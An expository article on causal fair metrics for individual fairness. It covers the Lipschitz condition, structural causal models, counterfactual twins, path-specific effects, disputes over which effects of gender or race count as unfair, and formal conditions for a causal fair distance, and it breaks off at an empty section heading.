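# Causal fair metrics for individual fairness

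## Individual fairness, causal models and counterfactual twins

Individual fairness requires automated decisions, such as which applicants a bank lends to or a university admits, to give similar outcomes to people who are close under a stated distance. Group standards work on averages instead. Demographic parity, for instance, holds when predictions have the same distribution among men as among women. A causal fair metric is one way to supply the distance for individual fairness. It starts from a causal model of how a sensitive attribute (a feature, such as sex or race, on which a decision should not depend) affects a person's other features. The metric puts a person at distance zero from the version of that person who, according to the model, would have existed with a different sex or race.

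The need for a distance predates computing, because "treat likes alike" has no content until somebody decides who is like whom. Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that this decision requires values from outside the principle, and that the principle is superfluous once those values are supplied. He concluded that people should give up the rhetoric of equality altogether. His argument also applies to algorithms, but his conclusion is less convincing there, because a bank that publishes its distance has committed itself to a standard that outsiders can check on any pair of applicants.

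### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the slogan into an inequality. Write M(x) for the probabilities with which a decision rule M gives person x each possible outcome, d(x, y) for the distance between two people, and D for a distance between two sets of probabilities. The rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of people,

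D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no loan decision, and with the simplest choice of D, the left side is the gap between the two applicants' chances of approval. If the applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Later papers usually add a constant L, so the gap may be at most L times the distance. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023) uses this form and also gives a coarser version with a cut-off, in which any two people within a distance δ of each other must get outcomes within ε of each other.

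If a bank gives every applicant a definite yes or no, its decisions for any two applicants differ by either 0 or 1, so it would have to give the same answer to any two applicants less than 1 apart. Randomising the decisions lets the chance of approval fall gradually as applicants get weaker.

The condition does not determine a decision rule by itself. For example, a bank that approves everyone with the same probability satisfies it under any distance d. Dwork and colleagues therefore choose, among the rules that satisfy the condition, the one with the smallest expected loss to the decision-maker. They show that finding this rule is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The loss represents the bank's commercial interests, and d represents society's view of which people are similar. They also consider demographic parity insufficient, because a firm can accept members of a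 protected group at the same rate as everyone else but choose the wrong members, perhaps to justify later discrimination against the group.

Much therefore depends on the distance d. Mathematically, "Fairness Through Awareness" requires only that d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero from a person to themselves. Two different people can also be at distance zero, which a causal distance will need to allow. It is much harder to meet the paper's other requirement, that d reflect how similar people are for a particular task. Two people who are close for a loan need not be close for a medical diagnosis. Ideally d captures the truth about who is similar for that task, or failing that, society's best current approximation. The paper assumes that d is public and open to argument and revision, with a regulator typically imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing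 it. Lenders and universities, it notes, already use distances of a sort, in the form of credit scores and combinations of grades and test results.

They called justifying access to such a distance "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. They said that existing machine-learning techniques can partly automate comparing two people from the same group, but that comparing people from different groups is harder and may take human insight and domain knowledge. A causal model is an attempt to write that knowledge down.

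Fifteen years on, the difficulty remains. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) observes that defining the agreed distance would seemingly require first solving a hard fairness problem. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) identifies the need for a distance as the main practical barrier to the approach, and *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the bottleneck that has prevented wide adoption. Others doubt that more engineering will help. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), similarity between people is an "essentially contested construct", and any practical measure of it will probably fail to capture what it is meant to. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that choosing the distance requires prior moral judgements,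 so individual fairness can be one tool against bias but cannot define what fairness is.

A causal model does not resolve these objections, because somebody still has to decide which attribute is sensitive and which of its effects should count. But it turns part of the dispute into a question about what causes what, which evidence can help answer.

### Deleting or flipping the attribute

A simpler approach than building a causal model is to delete the gender column and compare people on the remaining data. Dwork and colleagues reject this because other data can encode the same information. They cite an informal study of Facebook users, nicknamed "Gaydar", which predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Deleting the profile field that records his own preference would therefore hide very little. They use the word "awareness" in their title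 because the distance has to take the sensitive attribute into account. The classifier doesn't need access to the attribute, since an auditor can check the classifier against a distance that uses data the classifier never had.

The other remedy is to keep the gender column and compare each person with a copy in which only the gender entry differs. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) works through an example in which a 27-year-old man with an income of 65K has a 60 per cent chance of getting a loan, and the question is whether his chance would be the same if he were a woman. Changing only the gender entry leaves the income at 65K, but gender influences other features, directly and indirectly, and income may well be one of them. The copy therefore describes a woman with his income, who may be quite different from the woman he would have been. Ehyaei and colleagues note that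 earlier research often took this shortcut, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) likewise traces shortcomings of individual fairness to distances that ignore causal structure.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each feature as a function of its direct causes and one exogenous variable. The exogenous variable is unobserved and represents everything else that affects the feature but that the modeller left out. No feature in the model causes it.

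The equations differ from ordinary algebra in how they handle outside interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. If the knob is set to high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, the equations give a high flame and well-done meat. If someone then forces the flame to low by other means, this intervention is represented by replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and keeping the other equations. The solution is now rare meat. The gas level is still high, because an intervention on a variable affects only that variable and those that depend on it.

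In the grill example, anyone can see the position of the knob. With people, most of the outside influences are hidden, so the modeller has to make assumptions about them. The fairness papers generally assume that the exogenous variables are independent, which rules out a hidden common cause of two features, such as family wealth that affects both a daughter's education and her job prospects. They also assume that no variable causes itself, either directly or through other variables.

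There is a long-running debate about whether attributes such as gender and race can count as causes, since no experimenter can intervene on them. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, firmly argues that they can, because the equations make no distinction between variables that people can manipulate and those they cannot. He is right that the calculation works, but this does not settle whether "had this person been of another race" describes one definite alternative, which depends on what the modeller takes race to be.

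### The three steps of a counterfactual

The effect of an intervention is what would happen on average if someone set a variable to a given value. Judging fairness towards an individual requires knowing what would have happened to this person had that value been different, given everything already known about them. Pearl illustrates the difference with a guessing game. A player bets on a fair coin, winning a dollar for a correct guess and losing a dollar for a wrong one. Guessing heads and guessing tails do equally well on average, so an experiment comparing them would find no effect. Yet a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost.

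Computing this second, personal kind of answer from a causal model takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. They apply to a sensitive attribute as follows.

1. Abduction: from the person's observed features, infer the values of their exogenous variables.
2. Action: replace the equation for the sensitive attribute with the new value.
3. Prediction: keep the inferred exogenous values and recompute every other feature from the equations.

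Abduction makes the answer specific to one person by carrying over into the imagined case everything about them that the sensitive attribute did not cause. It does not always give a definite result. In another of Pearl's examples, a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and two independent fair coin flips determine whether there is oxygen and whether a match is struck. If we learn only that there was no fire, three equally likely combinations remain, and a match was struck in just one of them. The chance that there would have been a fire with oxygen is therefore one third, whereas supplying oxygen without knowing anything about the past gives a chance of one half.

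Many fairness papers avoid this complication by using an additive noise model, in which each exogenous variable is added to a function of the direct causes and can therefore be recovered exactly by subtraction. Additive noise is a strong assumption about the world. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the three steps *define* what a counterfactual is within a model, so the answer depends heavily on the model's details, including exactly how the exogenous variables enter. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), which restates the procedure, calls it elegant but cautions that its prerequisites may limit where it applies.

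The three steps produce a counterfactual twin, which is the set of feature values a person would have had, according to the model, with another value of the sensitive attribute. An attribute with several values gives each person several twins. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) used this comparison to define counterfactual fairness, which requires that the distribution of a person's prediction be the same had their sensitive attribute been different. They considered it a strength of individual fairness that it does not specify a distance, because this makes the idea general, but also a weakness, because it leaves no unified way to define similarity.

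### A man and his twin

A small example makes all of this concrete. It comes from Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, and has three features: gender G (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), education E and income I. The equations are

E = G + u_E

I = G + 2E + u_I

where u_E and u_I are the exogenous variables, independent of each other and each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In this invented population, being a man adds one unit to education. It also adds one unit to income directly, and each unit of education adds two more. The units are arbitrary, and a negative income is merely a low one.

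Suppose a man has E = 1 and I = 1. Abduction gives u_E = 1 − 1 = 0 from his education and u_I = 1 − 1 − 2 = −2 from his income. The action step sets G to 0. Prediction then gives E = 0 + 0 = 0 and I = 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, so his twin is a woman with education 0 and income −2.

Comparing the man and his twin with their own groups shows why the twin is a sensible counterpart. The average man in this model has education 1 and income 3, and the average woman has 0 and 0. The man and his twin both have exactly average education for their gender and an income two units below average. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi interpret u_E and u_I as intrinsic talents for study and for earning. That interpretation is generous, since these two numbers also include everything missing from the model, such as luck and the quality of the local school.

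We measure similarity in the ordinary way, by adding the absolute differences in education and income, and count two people as similar if the total is below 0.1. The man and his twin differ by 1 in education and by 3 in income, so the total is 4, forty times the cut-off. Because the equations are linear, the same holds for every man and his twin.

With a distance of 4 between the twins, the Lipschitz condition gives almost no protection from gender bias to the pair that most needs it. Two probabilities of approval can't differ by more than 1, so with L = 1 the condition places no limit on the gap, and the bank may approve the man with certainty and reject his twin with certainty. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative measure based on ratios of probabilities, but under it a distance of 4 would still let one twin's chance of a loan be about 55 times the other's.

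The ordinary distance also goes wrong when gender stays fixed. Suppose the man's u_E were 0.05 higher, a change one would expect to barely affect his standing. His education rises to 1.05, and because education feeds into income, his income rises to 1 + 2.1 − 2 = 1.1. The total change is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which is over the cut-off, so he no longer counts as similar to the man he was before the change. The same change of 0.05 in u_I would have moved him by only 0.05. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) tracks such knock-on effects with a matrix whose entries give the total change in one feature for a unit shift in the equation of another. Here a unit shift in the education equation adds 1 to education and 2 to income, so the summed distance weights differences in u_E three times as heavily as differences in u_I. These weights result from each feature's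 position in the causal chain rather than from any judgement about fairness.

The ordinary distance can also err in the other direction. Suppose a woman has the same education and income as the man, E = 1 and I = 1. Her ordinary distance from him is zero, so the condition requires the bank to treat them exactly alike. But the same equations give her u_E = 1 and u_I = 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, each a full standard deviation above his, because she reached the same education and income without the additions that the model gives to men.

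| Person | G | E | I | u_E | u_I | Ordinary distance from the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| His twin | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| The man with u_E raised by 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.15 |
| A woman with his education and income | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The problem comes entirely from the causal links. Ehyaei and colleagues compare this model with a second one, in which gender, education and income do not affect one another. There the man's twin is a woman with E = 1 and I = 1, at distance zero, and raising u_E by 0.05 moves him by 0.05, which is under the cut-off. The ordinary distance works well in that model. When gender does affect education and income, reweighting the two features cannot fix the distance. The twins differ in both features, so a positive weight on either one leaves them at a nonzero distance, and a weight of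 zero on both would make everybody identical. A distance that brings twins together has to subtract the effect of each person's gender from their education and income before comparing people.

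## Choosing the causal model and the effects to remove

How much to subtract depends on judgments about which attributes are sensitive, which of their effects are unfair, and whose account of the causes to believe. More fundamentally, "the same person with another sex or race" may not describe anything.

### Which attributes are sensitive

Kusner and colleagues take the list of sensitive attributes as given, but argue that it should typically also include any causes of those attributes in the model. Suppose a lender treats race as sensitive, and its causal model has an arrow from the mother's race to the applicant's. Changing the applicant's race in the model doesn't change the mother's race, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. A score based on the mother's race would therefore be the same for an applicant and their twin, so it would pass a test of counterfactual fairness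 while sorting applicants largely by race. Kusner and colleagues attribute this problem to the list rather than the test, and argue that if race is sensitive, the mother's race should be on the list too.

The choice of protected attributes would affect a distance in the same way. If the mother's race is not on the list, it counts as an ordinary feature. Two applicants who differ only in that respect are then a nonzero distance apart, so the lender may treat them differently. Adding it to the list removes that difference from the distance.

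*Causal Fairness Analysis* objects that this condition is very hard to meet, because the modeller has to know and measure every cause of the sensitive attribute. Its main example is redlining, where lenders reject applications from certain postcodes. Race is often correlated with where people live, but a modeller need not claim that either causes the other, since the correlation may come from a history that nobody recorded. The paper finds similar correlations in two datasets that fairness researchers often use. Race is correlated with age and sex in one, and gender is correlated with age and race in the other.

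Causal definitions of fairness mostly permit correlations that arise from a common cause, because, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out, they follow only paths that start at the sensitive attribute. Definitions of health disparities count these correlations. The advice to add the causes of the sensitive attribute therefore works well for the mother's race, which is clearly a cause, but gives little guidance on a postcode. The modeller has to judge separately whether to allow a correlation with postcode, and the data may not help. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives the example of a firm hiring accountants in a profession that women tend to leave early, so that female candidates are younger. The resulting differences may be acceptable if the women leave willingly for other work, but they look unfair if bad treatment drives them out. The hiring records could be identical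 in both cases.

### Which effects are unfair

The standard example of an acceptable effect comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1970s, the university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes how the gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to the competitive ones. Gender can affect admission directly or through the choice of department. Kusner and colleagues judge the second route acceptable if applicants control that choice.

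Path-specific fairness distinguishes between fair and unfair causal paths from the sensitive attribute to the decision. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) defines a decision as fair to a person if they would have received the same decision had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to compute this counterfactual by working through the features from causes to effects, passing on the changed value of the attribute along unfair paths and the actual value everywhere else. If every path is unfair, the definition reduces to ordinary counterfactual fairness.

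This is closer to how courts think. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) cite a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or age "and everything else had been the same". They take the last phrase to mean keeping the person's job qualifications as they were under their actual gender. Which qualifications to keep depends on the job. A fitness test may be a reasonable hurdle for builders and an unreasonable one for accountants, even if gender affects the results equally in both cases. Recent work has not found a general rule either. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves the choice of unfair paths to ethical standards and context.

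Separating the paths can also reveal discrimination that does not show up in the total effect. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives the example of a hypothetical firm where women perform one unit better than men on average, but a biased executive pays men one unit more for the same performance. The two effects cancel, so every employee earns what they would have earned as the other gender. The firm therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness even though it underpays women for their work.

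In real data, the effects along different causal paths can differ a lot in size. In the same work's analysis of 2018 census data on US government employees, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The estimated direct effect of gender was about $9,980, and the effect through marital status, education and type of work was about $5,126. Someone who considered all of the second effect legitimate would still have to explain the direct effect.

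A modeller cannot tell from data alone whether a sensitive attribute affects a prediction through an unfair path. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature "resolving" if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way we accept, as when gender influences the choice of department. The paper proves that even after the modeller has chosen the resolving features, no criterion computed from the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether gender affects the most accurate predictor by some other route. This is because two different causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution.

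The early methods also differ in how they handle unfair paths. Nabi and Shpitser keep the average effect along these paths within chosen bounds. They then predict by averaging over the features the paths run through, which discards the information those features carry about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct each person's features with the usual twin calculation, but change gender only along the unfair links, which produces what could be called a path-specific twin.

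### A twin with the same education

The man with E = 1 and I = 1 has exogenous variables u_E = 0 and u_I = −2. Suppose the bank's regulator accepts the effect of gender on education, perhaps because it regards schooling as a free choice, but does not accept the extra unit of income that men get directly. His education then stays at 1, and only the direct gender term in the income equation changes, so I = 0 + 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. His path-specific twin is a woman with education 1 and income 0, while his full twin had education 0 and income −2.

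To put this woman at distance zero from him, the metric has to compare E and u_I, instead of u_E and u_I as in the full version. Two people with the same E and u_I can differ in income only by the one unit that comes directly from gender. If we add up the absolute differences, the man is now 1 away from his full twin, because she has one unit less education and the regulator allows education to count. The average man and the average woman are also 1 apart, whereas the full version puts them at zero. The woman who shares his education and income is 1 away from him instead of 2. Raising his u_E by 0.05 moves him by only 0.05, because the resulting rise in income no longer adds to the distance.

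Other judgements about what is acceptable give other twins, with the causal equations unchanged throughout.

| Effects of gender that the regulator accepts | Twin's education | Twin's income | The distance compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | u_E and u_I |
| The effect on education, and whatever follows from it | 1 | 0 | E and u_I |
| The direct effect on income only | 0 | −1 | u_E and G + u_I |
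| Any effect on income, by whatever route | 0 | 1 | u_E and I |
| Any effect on education or income | 1 | 1 | E and I |

A regulator that says "We accept the effect on income" would need to specify which paths it accepts, because the statement is ambiguous. If income is a resolving feature in the sense of Kilbertus and colleagues, it blocks every path through it, including the one from gender through education, and the twin keeps an income of 1. If the regulator accepts only the direct arrow from gender to income, the twin's income falls to −1, because she loses the two units from extra schooling.

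The last row of the table is the ordinary distance, which compares education and income and ignores gender. So deleting the gender column, or flipping it and leaving everything else unchanged, is the right remedy for someone who accepts every effect of gender on qualifications and objects only to the bank using gender directly. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) likewise notes that if a prediction is made without the sensitive attribute, that attribute has no direct effect to remove.

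No published causal fair metric seems to allow for acceptable paths. *Causal Fair Metric* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023) requires the distance between a person and their full twins to be zero, but the distance on E and u_I is 1. Extending the metric looks easy when a regulator accepts a feature outright, because one only has to replace that feature's exogenous variable with its observed value. This lets gender affect the comparison again, which is what accepting the path means.

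Some published methods come close. In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) use an example with gender, education, salary and loan repayment. Their software, fairadapt, changes each woman's record to what it would have been had she been a man, but keeps any resolving features at their observed values. They train classifiers on the rewritten records but do not measure distances between them. Ordinary distances between these records would be path-specific. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a distance for situation testing, which compares a possible victim of discrimination with similar people inside and outside the protected group. The distance uses only the direct causes of the decision, excluding the sensitive attribute. If the bank decides on education and income, this is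 again the distance in the last row of the table.

If schools turned girls away, a bank that accepts the effect of sex on education passes the schools' discrimination on to its borrowers, and the arithmetic does not show this. But a bank that accepts no paths has to ignore real differences in schooling that may affect whether people repay. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that accepting some features can improve predictions but makes fairness technically harder to achieve, because there are more pairs of cases to equalise.

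### When experts disagree about the graph

Suppose a second expert agrees with the income equation but thinks gender has no effect on education. She says men at this bank have more schooling only because of who applies there. In her model, the man's education stays at 1 when his gender changes, and his income falls to 0. She therefore gives him the same twin as the regulator who believes gender affects education and accepts that effect as fair. Denying an effect and accepting it have the same consequences for the distance, so people can easily present a moral view as a factual one. A survey of the whole population could test her claim by showing whether men outside the bank's applicants also have more schooling, but it could not show whether the effect, if it exists, should be accepted.

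*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) proposed enforcing an approximate form of counterfactual fairness in every candidate model at once. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes this method as an optimisation problem with a tolerance ε. In the loan example, the man's score and his twin's may differ by at most ε, whichever expert supplies the twin.

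The tolerance matters. If ε is zero, the bank has to satisfy both experts exactly. Under the first expert's model, the man must get the same score as a woman with education 0 and income −2. Under the second expert's model, that woman must get the same score as a man with education 0 and income −1. Under the first model again, that man's twin is a woman with education −1 and income −4, and so on down. Everybody in this chain must get the same score and has u_I = −2, but education drops by one unit with each round. A score that never falls as education rises, for a given u_I, would therefore have to ignore education completely. Neither expert asked for that, since the first objects only to gender's contribution to education and the second doesn't object to education.

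A positive tolerance ε lets the bank use education a little. A score of u_I + kE gives the man k more than his twin in the first model and the same as his twin in the second, so it satisfies both experts whenever k is at most ε. Neither expert's causal knowledge determines what ε should be.

The alternative is to merge the models first. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) borrows from the theory of how groups combine their members' judgements. A simple vote on each arrow can produce a loop, which the twin calculation cannot handle. If one expert draws X → Y → Z, another draws Y → Z → X and a third draws Z → X → Y, each of the three arrows gets two votes out of three, and the merged graph is a loop that none of them drew. Even when the vote gives a usable graph, the distance no longer reflects the outvoted expert's objection, whereas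 the tolerance method keeps it as a constraint.

It may help to be modest about the chosen model. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), which uses twins to look for discrimination in past decisions, says such a dataset has no ground-truth causal model. It treats the model as a view of the problem that stakeholders and domain experts have agreed on, which need not be the only view or the correct one. That seems right for choosing which paths are acceptable, but it goes too far for the arrows, since people can agree on an arrow and be wrong about it.

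### Does the twin describe anybody?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the problem arises before any of these choices. Causal models assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can be changed without disturbing the others. A model with an arrow from sex to education therefore assumes that sex exists separately from education, jobs and pay, and causes them. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to have a given sex in a given society, just as scoring more goals than the other side is part of winning a football match, not an effect of winning it. If education is related to being a man in a similar way, the equation E = G + u_E misdescribes the relation, and there is no separate attribute for the twin calculation to switch.

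This argument seems especially strong against path-specific twins, because they need gender to take one value for income and another for education. The woman with education 1 and income 0 would be someone whose sex has changed while part of what makes up her sex has not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of what constitutes a social group, and asking how the group's meaning would change if some of its parts changed. Such a diagram might help a regulator say what is wrong with a practice, but it is less clear how a bank would use one to compare two applicants.

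Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which theory of race would make sense of switching a person's race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social position created by history and power, one cannot plausibly change it for one person and hold the rest of that person fixed. That leaves the theory that race is a biological trait, which they consider scientifically outdated and possibly harmful. They also object that a Latina applicant could have been non-Latina in countless ways, and that any choice of what to hold fixed reflects somebody's standpoint. They do not call for a ban on such counterfactuals, but they want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and why they hold everything else about a person constant. A published list of acceptable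 paths would partly meet the last request.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller interventions, each of which might be possible on its own even though nobody could carry them all out together. They also point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications to change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply, arguing that there is no agreed perception of race either, so researchers must still first say what race is. Their argument is a problem for anyone who wants a single figure for "the effect of perceived race". It is weaker against a particular experiment that changed the names on applications, although a name may suggest class as well as race.

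Kilbertus and colleagues make the most useful version of the reply. They separate the attribute from its proxies, such as a name, a person's appearance or the language spoken at home, and they intervene only on the proxies. In their linear example, a feature X depends on the attribute A, a proxy P and an independent term N, so that X = αA + βP + N. The score is λ₁P + λ₂X. If someone sets the proxy to a value p, the score becomes

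(λ₁ + λ₂β)p + λ₂(αA + N).

The score stops depending on p when λ₁ = −λ₂β, and it then equals λ₂(X − βP). The bank subtracts what the name contributed to X and leaves the rest, including any influence of A that does not pass through the proxy, here αA. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, because it allows every path except those that run through a proxy. Under their sceptical viewpoint, every path is suspect except those that run through a resolving feature.

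This makes one of the twins in the table defensible. Suppose the direct unit of income is entirely due to employers paying more to people they take to be men. We can then ask what this man would earn if employers had taken him for a woman. His education would still be 1 and his income would be 0, the same values as the path-specific twin. We don't have to imagine him with another sex, and an experiment with names could at least approximate the change. The full twin requires a much larger change, because parents, teachers and employers would all have had to treat him as female since birth. It is a bold assumption that his u_E and u_I would have stayed the same.

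A bank can also use the full twin without claiming that she is who the man in the example would have been. Plečko and Meinshausen match a woman who has more education than 60 per cent of women with a man who has more than 60 per cent of men. They admit that nobody can test the counterfactual reading of this match. But if there are no resolving features and nothing in the model causes gender, a classifier trained on their adapted data satisfies demographic parity even when that reading is false. The man and his full twin have the same standing within their own groups, which is a fact about the two groups as the model describes them. A bank could compare people by their standing within their own group and defend this by arguing that the gaps between the groups are unjust. It would still have to say who belongs to which group, so Kasirzadeh and Smart's questions remain.

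It seems defensible to test how decision-makers respond to perceived gender at a stated point, or to match people across groups as a matter of policy. The least defensible use is telling a particular woman whom the bank has rejected what her education and income would have been had she been born a man. That requires the question to have a definite answer and the causal model to be right about a life she did not live.

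## Building the distance

Suppose a bank trusts the equations for gender, education and income, and accepts none of gender's effects on the other two as fair. It now needs a formula that gives a number for any two applicants. Ehyaei and colleagues set out what such a formula must satisfy in a 2023 preprint, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. They call a distance d a causal fair metric if it meets two conditions:

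- Twins: d is zero between a person and each of their counterfactual twins.
- Continuity: if a person's non-sensitive exogenous variables change by some amount δ, the distance between the person before and after the change varies continuously with δ, so it shrinks to zero as δ does.

The twin condition is the fairness requirement. If the man and his twin are at distance zero, the Lipschitz condition requires their chances of a loan to be equal, whatever the constant L.

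The continuity condition keeps the distance useful for people who are not twins. Without it, d could be 0 between twins and 1 between any other two people. The man would then be 1 away from a version of himself with u_E raised by 0.05, or even by a millionth. With L = 1, a bank would have to treat twins alike but could treat any other pair as differently as it liked.

Strictly speaking, d is a pseudometric, not a metric. Besides having the properties that Dwork and colleagues require of a distance, a metric has to obey the triangle inequality (going from A to C directly is never longer than going via B) and be zero only between a point and itself. Twins break the last rule because they are different points with zero distance between them, which a pseudometric allows. Two flats in the same tower, for example, share a spot on a street map because the map leaves out height. A causal fair metric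 leaves out gender in much the same way, once the causal model has supplied the right coordinates.

The preprint's text describes the distance as zero *only* for twins, but its formula states the weaker condition that twins are at distance zero. A distance that is zero between everybody would satisfy the formula, and a bank using it would have to give all applicants the same chance of a loan. The preprint probably means the stricter condition, since some of its later results depend on it.

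### From recourse advice to a general definition

The idea came out of work on algorithmic recourse, which means telling people rejected by an algorithm what they could change to be accepted. Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, wanted this advice to be robust, so that it still works if a person's details differ slightly from the record. They also wanted it to be fair, so that following it takes a person no more effort than it would take their twins.

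Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least 2 and tells anyone it rejects how much to raise their income. The man, whose income is 1, needs one more unit, and his twin, whose income is −2, needs four. The paper's solution is to give only advice that would work for the person, all their twins, and everyone close to any of them. As the distance that counts as close shrinks towards zero, the raise advised for all the twins approaches the largest that any of them needs, which is four units here. The man and his twin are now told to raise their incomes by the same amount, but only because the man's raise has gone from one unit to four, while his twin's is unchanged.

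In simulations with ordinary recourse, Ehyaei and colleagues found that the largest gap in cost between twins ranged from 0.55 to 3.4 times the average cost. Large gaps appeared even with classifiers that were not given the sensitive attribute. Their method reduced the gap to zero, which its construction guarantees.

An earlier paper on robust recourse by Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf had used a norm to define who is close. A norm measures the length of a change and doubles when the change doubles. This does not suit categories such as occupation, because nothing corresponds to twice the difference between a nurse and a teacher, or to adding 0.3 to an occupation. The later recourse paper therefore replaced the norm with a more general distance, and called a feature "protected" if all its values are at distance zero from one another. The set of people close to someone then automatically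 includes that person's twins. A feature could also be "partially protected", with only some of its values at distance zero.

In *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) turned this from a tool for giving advice into a distance for judging classifiers. They introduced the semi-latent space, the set of coordinates that all later versions use. They also dropped the recourse paper's assumptions about every categorical feature, so that only the sensitive ones need special treatment. But their distance works only for additive noise models, and although they explained how to build it, they didn't list the properties that any such distance should have.

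The two conditions supply that list. The preprint that states them aims to cover any structural causal model, so it redefines a small change to a person. Earlier papers added δ to the result of a feature's equation, whereas the preprint adds δ to the exogenous variable inside the equation. This makes no difference in an additive noise model. But suppose a feature records whether somebody owns a home, and equals 1 when an exogenous variable exceeds a threshold that depends on income, and 0 otherwise. Adding 0.05 to the result would give 0.05 or 1.05, neither of which is a valid value for the feature. Adding 0.05 to the exogenous variable still gives 0 or 1.

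The gain in generality is smaller than it looks, because a bank must recover two people's exogenous variables from their observed features before it can measure the distance between those variables. A record of home ownership, for example, does not reveal the exact exogenous value behind it. The preprint assumes that the features determine the exogenous values uniquely, and it still uses the additive formula to convert those values back to features.

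In a later paper on robust training (NeurIPS 2024), Ehyaei and colleagues renamed the idea a "causally fair dissimilarity function" and returned to additive noise models for simplicity, though they noted that other families of models allow the exogenous variables to be recovered too. They also loosened the definition by allowing infinite distances and dropping the triangle inequality. If the distance between two people is infinite, the Lipschitz condition places no limit on how differently a rule treats them.

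### Why comparing all the exogenous variables fails

Exogenous variables are natural to compare because the model assumes they are independent. A designer can choose a separate distance for each one and combine the distances, for example by adding them or taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Doing the same with the features themselves would count some differences twice, since extra education also affects income.

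In the running example, gender has no causes in the model, so its exogenous variable u_G is simply G. The man has the exogenous values (1, 0, −2) for gender, education and income, and his twin has (0, 0, −2). The absolute differences sum to 1. This is much better than the ordinary distance of 4, but it stays above zero for any positive weight on u_G.

Leaving out u_G would solve the problem here, but a further difficulty arises when the sensitive attribute has causes of its own. Ehyaei and colleagues illustrate it with two variables, V₁ and V₂, and two fair coin flips, U₁ and U₂, each of which comes up 0 or 1:

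V₁ = 2(U₁ − 0.5)

V₂ = V₁ × U₂

So the model can produce only four kinds of people (V₁, V₂): (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Let V₂ be the sensitive attribute, with possible values −1, 0 and 1. Changing V₂ does not affect its cause V₁, so the person (1, 1) has the twins (1, 0) and (1, −1). But no pair of coin flips produces (1, −1), because solving the second equation for U₂ gives −1/1 = −1, which is not a possible result of the flip. A distance defined on the possible exogenous values is therefore undefined for this twin.

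This can also happen in realistic models, such as the lender's, which has an arrow from the mother's race to the applicant's. If the lender treats only the applicant's race as sensitive, an applicant's twin keeps the same mother but may have a race that the model would never generate for a child of that mother.

### The semi-latent space

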